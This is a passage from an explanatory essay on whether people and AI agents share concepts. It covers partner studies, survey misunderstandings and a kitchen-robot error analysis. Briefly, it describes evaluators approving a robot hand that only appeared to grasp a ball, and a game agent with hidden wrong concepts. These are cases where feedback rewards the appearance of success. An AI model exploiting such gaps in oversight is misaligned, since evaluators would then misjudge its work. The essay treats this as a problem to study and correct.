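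In this last phase, each partner described one of the two remaining figures in each set, so Ji and colleagues could check whether partners described similar-looking figures in similar ways. They compared the descriptions as vectors, with identical descriptions scoring 1. After the game, partners' descriptions were more alike by 0.03, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.03.

The effect weakened along a curve as figures looked less like those in the game. This fits Shepard's law, which describes how people extend what they have learned about one thing to similar things. The effect was about the same size for figures with an obvious name, such as one most people would call a dog, as for figures without one, such as one that people called a lizard, a robot hand or a lighter. Partners described the figures with obvious names more alike throughout.

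If discussing a figure repeatedly had caused the change, descriptions should have converged more in the sets whose figure came up five times in the game than in those whose figure came up once. The evidence for this is weak. In the 2025 preprint, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.00, which includes no difference. The Bayes factor of 15.53, which measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another, looks more favourable. But the preprint gives the estimate as 0.01, which lies outside its own interval, so at least one of these numbers must be a misprint. It's also possible that a single discussion is enough, since pairs in the original tangram game put much of their effort into a figure the first time they discussed it.

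The partners' situation changed along with their experience, because they wrote the first descriptions alone but addressed the later ones to somebody they had just been talking to. They may have chosen plainer words the second time so that this person would understand, and plainer words make people sound more alike whoever they are talking to. If so, similarity should have increased more for figures with an obvious name, but Ji and colleagues did not find this. Still, two people who had each played with somebody else might also have become more alike.

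Ji and colleagues conclude that the partners had coordinated their concepts and not just memorized names for particular figures. The result counts against pure memorization, but a third explanation is possible. After 30 rounds, the words they have been using are fresh in both partners' minds, so both may say "rabbit" again when they see a figure that looks slightly like one, even if neither has changed how they group the figures. This would also produce a stronger effect for closer lookalikes.

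### Shared words without an agreement

Partners can start to share words even when they have no chance to settle on a name for a particular thing. In three experiments, Bangerter and colleagues gave some pairs the same cards every round and other pairs new cards each time. The pairs with new cards never saw a card again, so they could not form a conceptual pact about it. Their vocabulary still became less varied as the game went on, though the change was smaller than in pairs who kept the same cards. Those with new cards did not consistently need fewer words. The counts left out talk about where to put the cards, which can make up nearly 30% of what people say in this task, because pairs get more efficient at that too.

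Two people can therefore come to use the same words without having agreed on how to see any particular item. The experiments do not support a simple label account either, because the pairs with new cards had nothing to label for later use. These pairs also coped better than the others when everyone received new cards or a new matcher. Bangerter and colleagues suggest that they had worked out a general view of what the cards had in common, which is a kind of category learning. A director who sees an ice skater in one card may then look for people in the next cards, which she might otherwise have described as animals or geometric shapes. The pair would then share a task concept without having a pact about any card.

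Priming offers a simpler explanation for at least some of this. A director may say "the ice skater" because she and her matcher both know the name, or because it is the first phrase that occurs to her. The psychologist Boaz Keysar argued in 1997 that many experiments on common ground cannot separate these two causes, and the ordinary card-matching game has the same problem. People are more likely to reuse expressions they came up with themselves than ones their partner introduced, which fits the priming explanation. Priming cannot explain the changes of scheme in the maze game, but it could explain a shrinking vocabulary, and perhaps all of the 0.03 increase that Ji and colleagues found.

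What partners come to share may also not extend far. In an experiment by Schober and Carstensen, married couples were no more efficient than pairs of strangers at describing familiar and unfamiliar things to each other. The married couples must have agreed on names for many things over the years, but this did not help them with the new ones.

### Judging figures without naming them

Researchers have to measure how people group things without asking for words if they want to separate shared concepts from shared words. Poncelet-Romaneli, Glasman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning conceptual structure of referents through coordinated interaction*, did this with the 12 figures from the original tangram game. Before and after playing, each person used a slider to rate how similar the two figures in every pair were. The researchers then compared each person's ratings with those of their partner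 and of people who had played with somebody else.

Before the game, the average correlation was 0.43 between partners and 0.40 between people who were not partners. Afterwards it was 0.35 between partners and 0.28 between the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Both correlations fell, so partners did not converge, but theirs fell less, and they ended up closer to each other than to other people.

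This tentatively supports the concept account. The comparison included only 17 pairs, and Poncelet-Romaneli and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They tested the difference between partners and others before the game and again after it, but did not test whether the difference had grown by more than chance. They also measured how quickly people could match a spoken name to a figure. Partners were more alike in which figures took them longer (a correlation of 0.28) than other people were (0.10), and this difference disappeared for drawings of common objects. But each pair heard the names it had agreed on, so this result could come from shared labels alone.

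A better test would combine this design with that of Ji and colleagues. Before and after a game, each person would sort figures not used in the game, alone and without naming anything. They would also describe the figures, and the researchers would compare partners with people who had played with someone else.

| What the game changes | Partners' descriptions of undiscussed figures | Partners' sorting of undiscussed figures |
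|---|---|---|
| Only the names of discussed figures | No change | No change |
| Which words come to mind | More alike | No change |
| How both partners group figures | More alike | More alike |

Until somebody runs such a test, how strongly a shared word suggests a shared concept depends on what the two sides have used it for. A shared name for one object is good evidence that both can find that object, but of little else. When both sides keep applying a scheme correctly to new cases, as the players did in the maze, the evidence for a shared concept is much stronger, because every new box could have exposed a difference. Even a long run of agreement is weak evidence if all the cases resemble the C3 box. The kitchen robot would agree with its user about every wine glass and tumbler she owns, so she would learn more by asking it about the porcelain cup.

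## Misunderstandings that neither partner notices

Players in the maze game could discover at the next box that their schemes differed. But in many conversations, one person asks a question, the other answers, and both move on without any such check.

In a survey interview, the respondent and interviewer can misunderstand each other without noticing. Researchers can detect these misunderstandings because the agency behind the survey writes down exactly what it means by each term. One US government survey asks whether people have bought household furniture in the past year. A respondent who has bought only a floor lamp may well say yes. The official definition includes tables, chairs and beds but excludes lamps, so the correct answer is no. The yes sounds the same as one about an armchair, so the interviewer goes on to the next question.

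The kitchen robot's user is in much the same position as the survey respondent, except that the respondent has to adopt the survey's definition, whereas the robot should adopt the user's concept. Surveys are therefore better evidence of how a mismatch stays hidden than of how an agent should repair it.

### The lamp and the end table

Michael Schober, one of the psychologists behind the overhearer experiment, and Frederick Conrad published their first test of this in 1997 and also describe it in *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*. Twenty-two professional interviewers telephoned people in a laboratory and asked them 12 questions from government surveys. The respondents answered about invented people, so Conrad and Schober knew every correct answer. For their answers, the respondents used receipts, floor plans and short descriptions that the interviewers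 could not see.

Half of the cases were typical, such as a receipt for an end table, and half were atypical, such as the same receipt listing a floor lamp. Another atypical case was a woman who babysat for several families, which counts as one job under the official definition.

Half of the interviewers had to keep to a fixed wording. If a respondent asked what counted as furniture, these interviewers could only repeat the question or ask how the respondent interpreted it. The others read the same questions but could then explain them however they liked, even if the respondent hadn't asked.

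Respondents answered 97% of typical cases correctly under fixed wording and 98% when interviewers could explain. For atypical cases, the figures were 28% and 87%. The explanations lengthened the median interview from 3.4 minutes to 11.5.

Interviewers who explained things seldom misled respondents, though supporters of fixed wording worry that they will. Interviewers gave some wrong information in about 7% of the cases where they explained anything, and more than half of those respondents still answered correctly.

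Survey organisations rarely apply either rule this strictly. In *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) asked 11 other interviewers to work as they normally did. Their respondents answered correctly in 98% of the typical cases and 36% of the atypical ones. When these interviewers departed from the script in an atypical case, usually by asking their own question, accuracy rose to 79%.

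### The same questions at home

Half the laboratory cases were atypical by design, and such cases may be far rarer in real life. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, therefore interviewed 227 people from a national sample about their own homes and purchases. Everyone answered the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. The first interviewer always kept to the fixed wording. The second did so with 118 people but could explain the questions to the other 109.

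The evidence is indirect because nobody checked the answers against people's homes or receipts. People changed 22% of their answers when the second interviewer could explain the questions, and 11% when the interviewer could not. Of the purchases people listed, 95% fitted the official definitions when interviewers could explain the questions, compared with 57% under fixed wording. The median interview took nine minutes with explanations and five without.

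One respondent first counted five people living at home, including a sister at college. In a second interview a week later, the interviewer explained that students living away don't count, and the respondent changed the answer to four. The first interviewer had also heard about the sister, but could only ask how many people the respondent would say lived there.

Better wording would prevent some of these errors. In 130 of the 139 misunderstandings about moving expenses, people counted either their own travel or do-it-yourself costs such as truck rental, and a few extra words in the question could exclude both. Misunderstandings about furniture were less predictable, because they involved 23 of the 26 parts of its definition. Appliances accounted for 24 of them and lamps for only four. A question that ruled them all out would be too long to read aloud.

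In their later review, *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, Conrad and Schober estimate from this study that people's circumstances were atypical about 11% of the time. If the laboratory accuracy rates held at that frequency, fixed wording would produce correct answers 89% of the time, and free explanation 97%. A designer who saw only the 89% might conclude that people understood the questions well, even though most answers about atypical cases were wrong. Similarly, the kitchen robot could earn approval for nine movements out of ten and still have the wrong concept of "fragile".

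### A hundred cigarettes

Some misunderstandings do no harm. To find out how many, Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad (2018) studied 131 interviews about tobacco use in *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* After each interview, they asked the respondent what expressions such as "smoking" and "every day" had meant to them, then repeated the survey with standard definitions.

People interpreted these everyday expressions differently. One question was whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their entire life. Some people counted marijuana, pipes or cigars. Some left out cigarettes they had only taken a puff from or had not bought. When given a standard definition, 12% of respondents changed their answer to this question, which surveys use to separate smokers from people who have never smoked.

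Conrad and Schober's review describes an earlier analysis of 125 respondents that measured how often a difference in concepts affected an answer. Respondents' concepts differed from the researchers' on at least one feature more than 59% of the time, and when they did, the respondents' answers were unreliable 45% of the time.

In the other cases, the difference did not affect the answer. Someone who counts marijuana cigarettes but has smoked fewer than a hundred cigarettes in total will correctly say no. Her life contains no separating case for this question, just as a kitchen with only wine glasses and steel pans contains none. The mismatch remains, though, and may start to matter when her habits change or somebody buys a porcelain cup.

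Explanations sometimes helped in these interviews, but interviewers did not always offer one when respondents needed it. Other explanations failed, and a few seemed to leave respondents with a worse understanding. A brief explanation may correct one part of a concept but suggest something false about another.

### Why people do not ask

The simplest remedy would be to let respondents ask for help whenever they are unsure. Schober, Conrad and Fricker added three intermediate methods to compare this remedy with the two original methods. The accuracy figures below are for atypical cases.

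| What the interviewer could do | Correct answers | Median length in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Give no explanation | 28% | 3.4 |
| Read out the definition on request | 59% | 7.8 |
| Explain in their own words on request | 55% | 7.4 |
| Read out the definition, asked or unasked | 66% | 7.6 |
| Explain in their own words, asked or unasked | 87% | 11.5 |

The first and last rows use data from 1996 and the rest use data from 1998, but the respondents, questions and cases were comparable. Help on request roughly doubled accuracy, but more than 40% of the answers were still wrong. Interviewers who could offer help unasked and choose their own words got the best results, but they also spent a lot of time explaining typical cases that needed no explanation.

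Respondents who could get help asked for it in only 47% of atypical cases, compared with 16% of typical ones. A request was therefore a fairly good sign of trouble, but respondents who didn't ask for help couldn't be assumed to understand. Half of all the cases were atypical, so about 39% of the cases in which these respondents didn't ask for help were atypical.

People asked even less when the questions were about their own lives. In a transcribed sample of the household interviews, respondents asked for an explanation on 4% of the questions, although the interviewers had encouraged them to ask. In the smoking interviews, respondents virtually never asked and interviewers almost never offered help, according to Conrad and Schober's *Clarifying Survey Questions When Respondents Don't Know They Need Clarification*. Conrad and Schober think it didn't occur to either side that they might mean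 different things by "smoking".

People who do have doubts may still keep quiet. Conrad and Schober, in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, suggest that asking what an everyday word means is embarrassing and that putting the question well takes effort. They tested this by letting people answer on a computer, where clicking a highlighted term showed its definition, which removed the embarrassment and most of the effort. But people told only that definitions were available clicked on 23% of the questions, while those also told that they would need the definitions to answer accurately clicked on 81%. Both groups clicked about as often for typical cases as for atypical ones, so the warning made people more cautious without helping them recognise which cases were difficult.

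A person's stake in the answer also affects whether they check what a term means. The tangram games never varied this stake, but Conrad and Schober's review describes a later experiment that did. Some participants looked at a floor plan and answered a survey question about the number of bedrooms. Others looked up the rent for the same home in a table that listed prices by number of bedrooms. In atypical cases, such as a den that somebody slept in, people looking up information asked for the definition 48% of the time, compared with 23% for survey respondents. A misunderstanding would have spoiled the searchers' own results, while survey respondents' errors would have affected the researchers' data. The tasks also differed in other ways, such as that people doing a search choose their own question, but the result fits Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's view that people set their standard of understanding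 by what they need.

A user cares what happens to her own cups, so she may be more alert than a survey respondent. She may be less alert when she judges a robot's behaviour in somebody else's kitchen, or when a company pays her to rate a hundred attempts.

### Offering help without being asked

If people do not ask for definitions, a system has to decide when to offer them. In one version of the computer survey, the program offered a definition after the respondent had been inactive for a set time. This made little difference. Among people who had not been told that definitions were essential, accuracy on atypical cases was 55% with these offers and 49% without them. Most answered before the time ran out. A pause can be a sign of doubt, but someone who is sure that a lamp is furniture has no reason to pause.

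Another approach was to make respondents doubt their own interpretation. The question about how many people live in a house came with an extra sentence saying that live-in servants count. The addition was irrelevant to the difficult case, which might involve a child away at college. Respondents then opened the full definition in 43% of atypical cases, up from 25% with the original question. But their accuracy did not reliably improve, and they opened it almost as often in typical cases. Their answer times suggest that many never read the long definition after opening it.

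People do show signs of trouble, though they may not mean them as requests for help. On the telephone, respondents paused longer and said "um" more often in atypical cases. They were also more likely to describe their circumstances, saying "I bought a floor lamp" instead of yes or no. A listener can miss these signs. In a Dutch study of face-to-face interviews about club membership, people looked away more while giving answers that they later changed, but only when the interviewer was free to explain. The interviewers glanced at them during most of these moments but offered no more help than usual, perhaps because nobody had taught them what looking away might mean.

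An agent that watched for such signs would notice some of a user's doubts, but it would still miss misunderstandings when she has no doubts. The interviewers also had the advantage of knowing the official definitions, so they could guess which parts would cause trouble, whereas the robot does not know the user's definition of "fragile".

### How well people think they communicate

Survey respondents have little reason to suspect a misunderstanding, because somebody else chose the words. Speakers can also fail to notice when they are misunderstood. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to convey a particular meaning by saying an ambiguous sentence aloud, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle," where either person could be riding. The speakers overestimated how often listeners understood them. People who overheard the sentences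 and knew the intended meaning did not consistently make this error, so knowing the meaning cannot be the whole cause. Keysar and Henly think that speakers overestimate how much their own delivery reveals.

The error was smaller when the ambiguity lay in a single word. According to Henly, as reported in the University of Chicago Chronicle, speakers realised that intonation could not show which sense they meant. This gives the robot's user little reassurance, because Keysar and Henly's speakers knew the words were ambiguous, while nothing warns her that "fragile" is.

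Misunderstandings can go unnoticed even between trained people when the stakes are high. Researchers at the University of Chicago describe a study of hospital interns who handed over their patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the incoming intern did not recognise what the departing intern considered the most important information, although both thought the handover had gone well.

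Similarity between speaker and listener can make people overconfident. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when they listened to Spanish than when they listened to a distant Chinese dialect. Mandarin speakers showed the reverse pattern, so the effect was not peculiar to Spanish. Listeners' greater confidence with the closer language accounted for their greater overestimation. The study concerned whole languages, but it suggests a risk that a user will assume an agent fluent in her language also shares her concepts.

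People may also blame each other when a mismatch causes trouble. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer (2003) had small laboratory "firms" identify pictures of offices. As in the tangram game, each firm developed its own shorthand and became faster. When two firms with different shorthands merged, performance fell. The players had expected the merged firm to do better than it did, and they blamed the people from the other firm instead of the difference in shorthand. An agent that treats a user's consistent corrections as carelessness makes a similar mistake.

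Private codes explain why the merged firms had trouble, but people who have never belonged to such a group also differ in what they mean by common words. Marti and colleagues used people's similarity judgements to estimate how many versions of a concept exist in the population. Part of their method came from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of species from a limited sample. They found at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings for common nouns, although some may lead to the same behaviour in a given task.

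These differences are hard to see in ordinary examples. As *Everyday Concepts and Classification Errors* points out, a chair is a clearer example of furniture than a lamp, and people may be unsure where the boundary lies. Two people can therefore agree about chairs for years without learning whether they agree about lamps. If the kitchen robot waits for its user to mention a difference, it depends on her noticing one that she has no reason to expect. The robot itself has to look for cases like the porcelain cup and the enamel bowl, and ask about them before picking them up.

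## What feedback can carry between different concepts

Suppose the kitchen robot does ask about the porcelain cup, and its user answers every question carefully. If the robot still sorts objects only into glass and not glass, it will keep making some mistakes however many answers it gets. A short calculation shows how large the remaining error is.

### The error that more feedback leaves

The user's evaluation of an object, u, is +1 for fragile objects, which she wants the robot to carry slowly, and −1 for sturdy ones, which she wants carried at normal speed. All the objects in one of her groups have the same u. The robot learns its own score for each object and slows down when that score is positive. Because it treats all the objects in one of its groups alike, it can learn only scores that are constant within those groups.

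For each group, the robot has to settle on a single number, c. Let m be the average of u over the objects in that group. The robot's average squared error there is

average of (u − c)² = average of (u − m)² + (m − c)²

This follows from writing u − c as (u − m) + (m − c) and squaring it. The cross term, 2(u − m)(m − c), averages to zero over the group because u − m does. The average of (u − m)² is the variance of u within the group, which measures how much the user's evaluations differ there. The robot can make (m − c)² zero by choosing c = m, but the variance does not depend on c. The lowest error the robot can reach across all groups is therefore the average variance of u within a group, weighted by how often the robot meets objects from each group.

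More feedback only brings c closer to m. Suppose the robot picks n objects at random from a group, asks the user about each and uses the average answer as its score. Its expected error on the next object from that group is the variance times (1 + 1/n), which falls towards the variance as n grows but never drops below it.

Take a kitchen with ten objects, all of which the robot handles equally often.

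| Objects | User's evaluation | Robot's best score | Squared error for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four wine glasses | +1 | +0.6 | 0.16 |
| One thick glass chopping board | −1 | +0.6 | 2.56 |
| One porcelain cup | +1 | −0.6 | 2.56 |
| Four steel pans | −1 | −0.6 | 0.16 |

Four of the five glass objects have an evaluation of +1 and one has −1, so they average 0.6. The other five objects average −0.6. The robot chooses the wrong speed for the chopping board and the cup, and its average squared error is 0.64. The expected error is 0.704 after ten random answers about each group and about 0.641 after a thousand. The feedback still helps, since a robot that put all ten objects in one group would score everything 0 and have an error of 1.

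Other ways of learning change the scores but do not remove the limit. A robot that follows the majority in each group would score glass +1 and everything else −1, and would get the same two objects wrong. The robot's hypothesis space is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the user's true goal. One sign a robot could look for is that its error stops falling, although a careless user would cause this too.

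### Training without the separating cases

If the kitchen has no chopping board or porcelain cup during training, all the glass is fragile and everything else is sturdy, so the robot learns scores of +1 and −1 and its error is zero. No test on the eight remaining objects can distinguish its concept from the user's.

Then she asks it to empty a cupboard of twenty porcelain cups. It scores every cup −1 and carries all twenty at full speed. A robot trained on all ten objects would also carry them at full speed, because its score of −0.6 is negative too, but its error of 0.64 would have given someone a reason to investigate beforehand.

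The separating cases can also go unnoticed when they are present but rare. If one in a hundred of the objects that aren't glass is a porcelain cup, the variance in that group is 4 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.04. The robot then has a low average error even though it is wrong about every porcelain cup.

*GRAIL* (2026) describes a method for teaching game-playing agents spatial concepts, such as being on a ladder. In the video game Kangaroo, agents could earn reasonable scores with concepts that were systematically wrong. One agent's concept of being on a ladder was biased towards the top platform even when the ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earned such a large reward. This error was not apparent from the game scores, and the researchers found it by mapping where on the screen the agent applied the concept.

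### When a mismatch does no harm

Feedback works much better when the robot's grouping is merely too fine, so that each of its groups lies entirely inside one of the user's. Suppose the robot distinguishes thin glass, thick glass, porcelain and steel. The user's evaluation is constant within each of these four groups, so the variance is zero and the robot can match her exactly. The robot needs feedback on every group, but one careful answer about each is enough, so four answers cover all ten objects.

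A robot with the wrong groups may still do what the user wants, because she sees its actions and not its scores. It scores a wine glass 0.6 where she would give it 1, but it still slows down. If it carries everything on a padded tray that protects cups at full speed, the best action is the same for all ten objects and the mismatch makes no difference to her.

A mismatch can also do less harm when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a fragile object breaks whenever the robot carries it fast, and the user loses 10 points for each breakage and 1 point for each object carried slowly without need. Across the five objects that aren't glass, she loses an average of 2 points per object if the robot goes fast and 0.8 if it goes slowly. Going slowly is also better for glass, so the robot should carry all ten objects slowly. Nothing then breaks, and the user loses 5 points for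 the time wasted on the pans and the chopping board. She may decide that the robot is slow without suspecting that it has the wrong concept. To behave this way, however, the robot has to know how much she minds a breakage, which labels of +1 and −1 don't show.

### What the robot cannot see

Most robots describe a situation with many features instead of two groups, so the limit needs a more general form. Bobu and colleagues count a robot's representation of a task as aligned with a person's to the extent that a simple translation recovers the person's from the robot's:

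alignment = −(smallest total squared error of the translation) − λ × (number of dimensions the robot uses)

The translation is limited to weighted sums of the robot's features, because the robot might need too many labelled examples to learn a more complicated translation. The designer chooses λ, which sets the penalty for a large representation and so discourages irrelevant features, such as the shelf an object came from.

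Suppose the robot describes the ten objects with one feature for glass and one for not glass. The best translation gives +0.6 and −0.6, with a total error of 6.4, or 0.64 per object as before. A robot with a separate feature for each object has no translation error but uses ten dimensions instead of two, so it scores better only if λ is below 0.8. A single feature that measured fragility directly would score better than either.

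Some of what a translation loses may hardly matter to the user, while the rest may decide whether her cups survive. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, take this into account. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, with a list of weights w scaled to length 1. The learner doesn't see these features directly. It sees a version that a matrix A has transformed, and A may drop some features or merge them. The teaching risk is

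ρ(A; w) = the largest value of ⟨w, v⟩ over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Here v is a change in the features, Av = 0 means that the learner cannot see the change, and ⟨w, v⟩ is the amount by which it alters the true reward. The teaching risk is therefore the most that a change of length 1 can alter the true reward without the learner seeing it. It is 0 if nothing hidden from the learner affects the reward and 1 if the reward depends only on what is hidden.

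If each of the ten objects has its own feature and the robot sees only the totals for glass and not glass, the teaching risk is 0.8. This is the square root of the lowest reachable error, 0.64, so in this simple case each can be computed from the other.

Haug and colleagues use the risk, ρ, to bound how badly a learner can do. If the learner matches the teacher in everything it can perceive, their true rewards differ by at most ρ times the distance between their feature totals. Suppose the user carries four wine glasses and the porcelain cup slowly. The robot registers four glass objects and one other, which it could match by slowly carrying three wine glasses, the chopping board and a steel pan. If every object carried slowly earns its value of u, the user's demonstration earns 5 points and the robot's imitation earns 1. The gap of 4 points is within the bound of about 5.1.

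Better demonstrations don't necessarily help. In one of their examples, an agent moves along a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can detect only the middle cell. The best behaviour is to go to the right-hand end and move back and forth between the last two cells. The learner can't distinguish this from doing the same at the left-hand end, so it may end up in the two worst cells. If the teacher instead moves between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, she earns less, but the worst the learner can then do is move between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour. She can choose this safer demonstration only if she knows what the learner can't detect.

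In simulations on larger grids, with 100 features and randomly chosen limits on what learners could see, performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Learners with a fairly high risk often did well, so the formula was too pessimistic. They did best when distant rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones, because a learner then only had to find some good place eventually. Many of the differences these learners couldn't see did not affect what they should do.

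### The case for a flexible learner

So far the robot's groups and features have been fixed, but many modern agents learn their own. This suggests a simple answer to the whole problem, which is that a flexible enough learner with enough feedback will acquire the user's concept. The argument needs four premises:

1. The learner can express the user's concept.
2. The feedback covers the situations in which that concept makes a difference.
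3. The feedback tracks the concept.
4. Among all the rules that fit the feedback, the learner chooses one that also agrees with the user in new situations.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows. The first is the easiest to satisfy. Bobu and colleagues note that a robot that learns directly from camera images has, in theory, all the information it needs to recover the person's representation, if its sensors pick up what matters.

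Flexibility also makes learning harder. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) makes this precise for systems that have to choose good responses without knowing the reward. It defines the alignment dimension as the largest number of paired choices for which the goals a system considers possible allow every combination of right answers. It proves that a set of goals is learnable, in the paper's sense, exactly when this dimension is finite.

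In the kitchen, the robot chooses between slow and fast for each object. A robot whose only concepts are glass and not glass can choose independently for one glass object and one other object, but it must make the same choice for any third object as for one of those two. Its alignment dimension is 2, so it can learn quickly, but it can't learn what the user wants. A robot that allows every combination of choices over an endless supply of objects has the user's goal among its hypotheses, but it would learn nothing about the next object from the correct choices for a million others. A useful learner has to rule out most rules in advance without ruling out the user's.

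Robots that adapt to people in their homes get little data, so they must limit their possible rewards to a small number of features, as *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) explains. Bobu and colleagues describe an experiment in which this restriction helped only when the features were good. When people had taught a robot the features one at a time, the alignment error was a third of the error with raw input, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

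### Covering the cases that matter

If the robot records twenty yes-or-no features of each situation, it can distinguish more than a million kinds of situation. No user will give feedback on all of them, but she may not need to. If the robot is undecided only between "made of glass" and "breaks when dropped", one answer about a porcelain cup is enough to decide between them. At best, each yes-or-no answer halves the number of remaining rules, so twenty well-chosen questions could pick out one rule from a million. A few answers can therefore be enough when the robot starts with a short list of rules that contains the right one and someone chooses the questions well.

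Ordinary feedback is rarely so well chosen. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that people demonstrating a task may underemphasize a feature because they have too much to think about or because the movement is physically difficult. The training may also leave out relevant situations. For example, a user who finds it awkward to guide the robot's arm around a full shelf may only show it how to carry things across an empty counter.

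The second premise therefore depends on the fourth. However much feedback the user gives, there will be situations she has never shown the robot, and its behaviour in them depends on how it generalises.

### Feedback that tracks something else

A user's feedback can mislead a robot when she doesn't know the facts. Suppose she thinks her acrylic tumblers are glass and tells the robot to carry them slowly. A robot that correctly identifies acrylic concludes that she wants acrylic carried slowly, when she gave the instruction because she thought the tumblers were glass. Similarly, if the robot chips the underside of a plate, she may approve of its work because she hasn't seen the damage.

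Lang and Forré (2025) study this problem in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. One of their examples is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that knew they believed the hand was grasping the ball could credit their approval to grasping, which is what they liked.

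In Lang and Forré's model, a person likes or dislikes each feature of the agent's behaviour to some degree. Her true evaluation adds up these likings, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. Her feedback does the same sum with the strengths she believes are present:

true evaluation = sum of (actual strength × liking)

feedback = sum of (believed strength × liking)

If the agent knows the user's features and what she believes in each case, it can try to infer how much she likes each feature from her feedback. In the paper's example, a child called Alice rates stories and cares about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She gives −3 to a story with rule-breaking and a moral lesson, 1 to one with non-linear storytelling and a moral lesson, and 0 to one with scariness and a moral lesson. A fourth story, with non-linear storytelling at strength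 3 and moral lessons at strength 2, gets 4. Only one set of values fits all four ratings: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons.

The method fails when the person never notices a feature. In another example, a reviewer rates four pieces of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. Her ratings fit the true goal and a goal that rewards vulnerabilities equally well, because how much she likes vulnerabilities does not affect any of her ratings. Adding one piece of code whose vulnerability she does notice removes the ambiguity, even though she still overlooks the other one. In Haug and colleagues' model, the learner could not see the hidden differences, whereas here the evaluator cannot see them. In both cases, the learner cannot determine from the feedback what those differences are worth.

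Nobody has a list of a real person's features, let alone of her beliefs. Lang and Forré show that the agent can use a richer model instead, as long as a linear map translates the model's features and beliefs into hers and her feedback leaves no ambiguity in the richer model. They propose to build one from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. To make it overlook what a person would, one might instruct it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and the paper is purely theoretical.

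Their approach corrects for false beliefs about what happened, which are different from a concept mismatch. The user with the acrylic tumblers, for example, may have exactly the same concept of fragility as the robot. A person's feedback can also reflect a simplified picture that she used to plan the task. In either case, an agent that takes the feedback at face value may adopt a concept that the person doesn't have.

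People's feedback can also mix up means and ends. The user may approve when the robot fetches a padded box, because the box will keep her glasses safe. If the robot concludes that she values fetching boxes for its own sake, it may keep fetching them when she has no use for them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight confusion of this kind leads to severe misalignment in a simple example.

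More feedback helps with random mistakes but not with a consistent bias that the learner doesn't know about. Even a learner that knows where feedback is unreliable needs many comparisons if those situations are rare. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers comparisons that are unreliable in a fraction α of situations, where the better option wins with a probability of either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. A learner that knows which situations these are can find out which probability applies by counting votes. The bound on the number of comparisons it needs contains the factor 1/(2αε²). If 1% of situations are affected and the votes split 60 to 40, this factor is 5,000.

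### Green, grue and gavagai

Even if the first three premises hold and everything the user has told the robot so far is correct, many rules still fit her feedback. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say which of them a learner should prefer.

In Goodman's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents it, a gemologist has examined many emeralds before a certain time t and found them all green. Goodman calls an object "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald she has examined is therefore also grue, so her observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the two hypotheses predict different colours for the first emerald she examines after t.

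The kitchen robot has the same problem. Everything the user has told it up to Friday fits both "carry fragile things slowly" and "carry fragile things slowly through Friday, and from Saturday carry only glass slowly". More feedback before Saturday can't help the robot choose between them, because the rules only differ from Saturday on.

Goodman argued that forbidding rules that mention a date does not help, because whether a rule needs a date depends on the concepts one starts with. He defined a second word, "bleen", for things that are examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", since a green thing is grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Which rule looks simpler also depends on one's starting concepts, and this matters for a robot even when no dates are involved. "Fragile" is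 one word to the user, but to the robot it may be a complicated combination of material, thickness and shape, while "on the top shelf" is a single measurement.

Goodman's own solution was that people prefer predicates with a better record of use. They have based many past predictions on "green" and none on "grue", so "green" is, in his term, better entrenched. This describes how people choose but gives no deeper justification. It may also explain why the fourth premise is less secure for a robot, which has its own history. If its training rewarded predictions based on shelves, then shelves are entrenched for it.

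In W. V. Quine's example of translation, a linguist studying an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" seems the natural translation, but the speaker might mean a part still attached to a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because whenever the linguist points at one of these he also points at the others. Quine claimed that one could interpret the word in any of these ways without significantly changing which sentences count as true (Williams, *Gavagai again*, 2008). In practice the linguist will choose "rabbit", but Quine held that this choice has no objective basis (*Quine's indeterminacies*, 2013).

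For a user and her robot, Goodman's problem is more serious than Quine's. Green and grue lead to different predictions after t, and the robot's two rules lead to different speeds on Saturday. If Quine is right, the different readings of "gavagai" need not ever change what anyone would say. A robot whose notion of a cup differed from the user's only in this way would bring the right cup every time. There would be no separating case, and no mismatch in how the user and the robot group situations.

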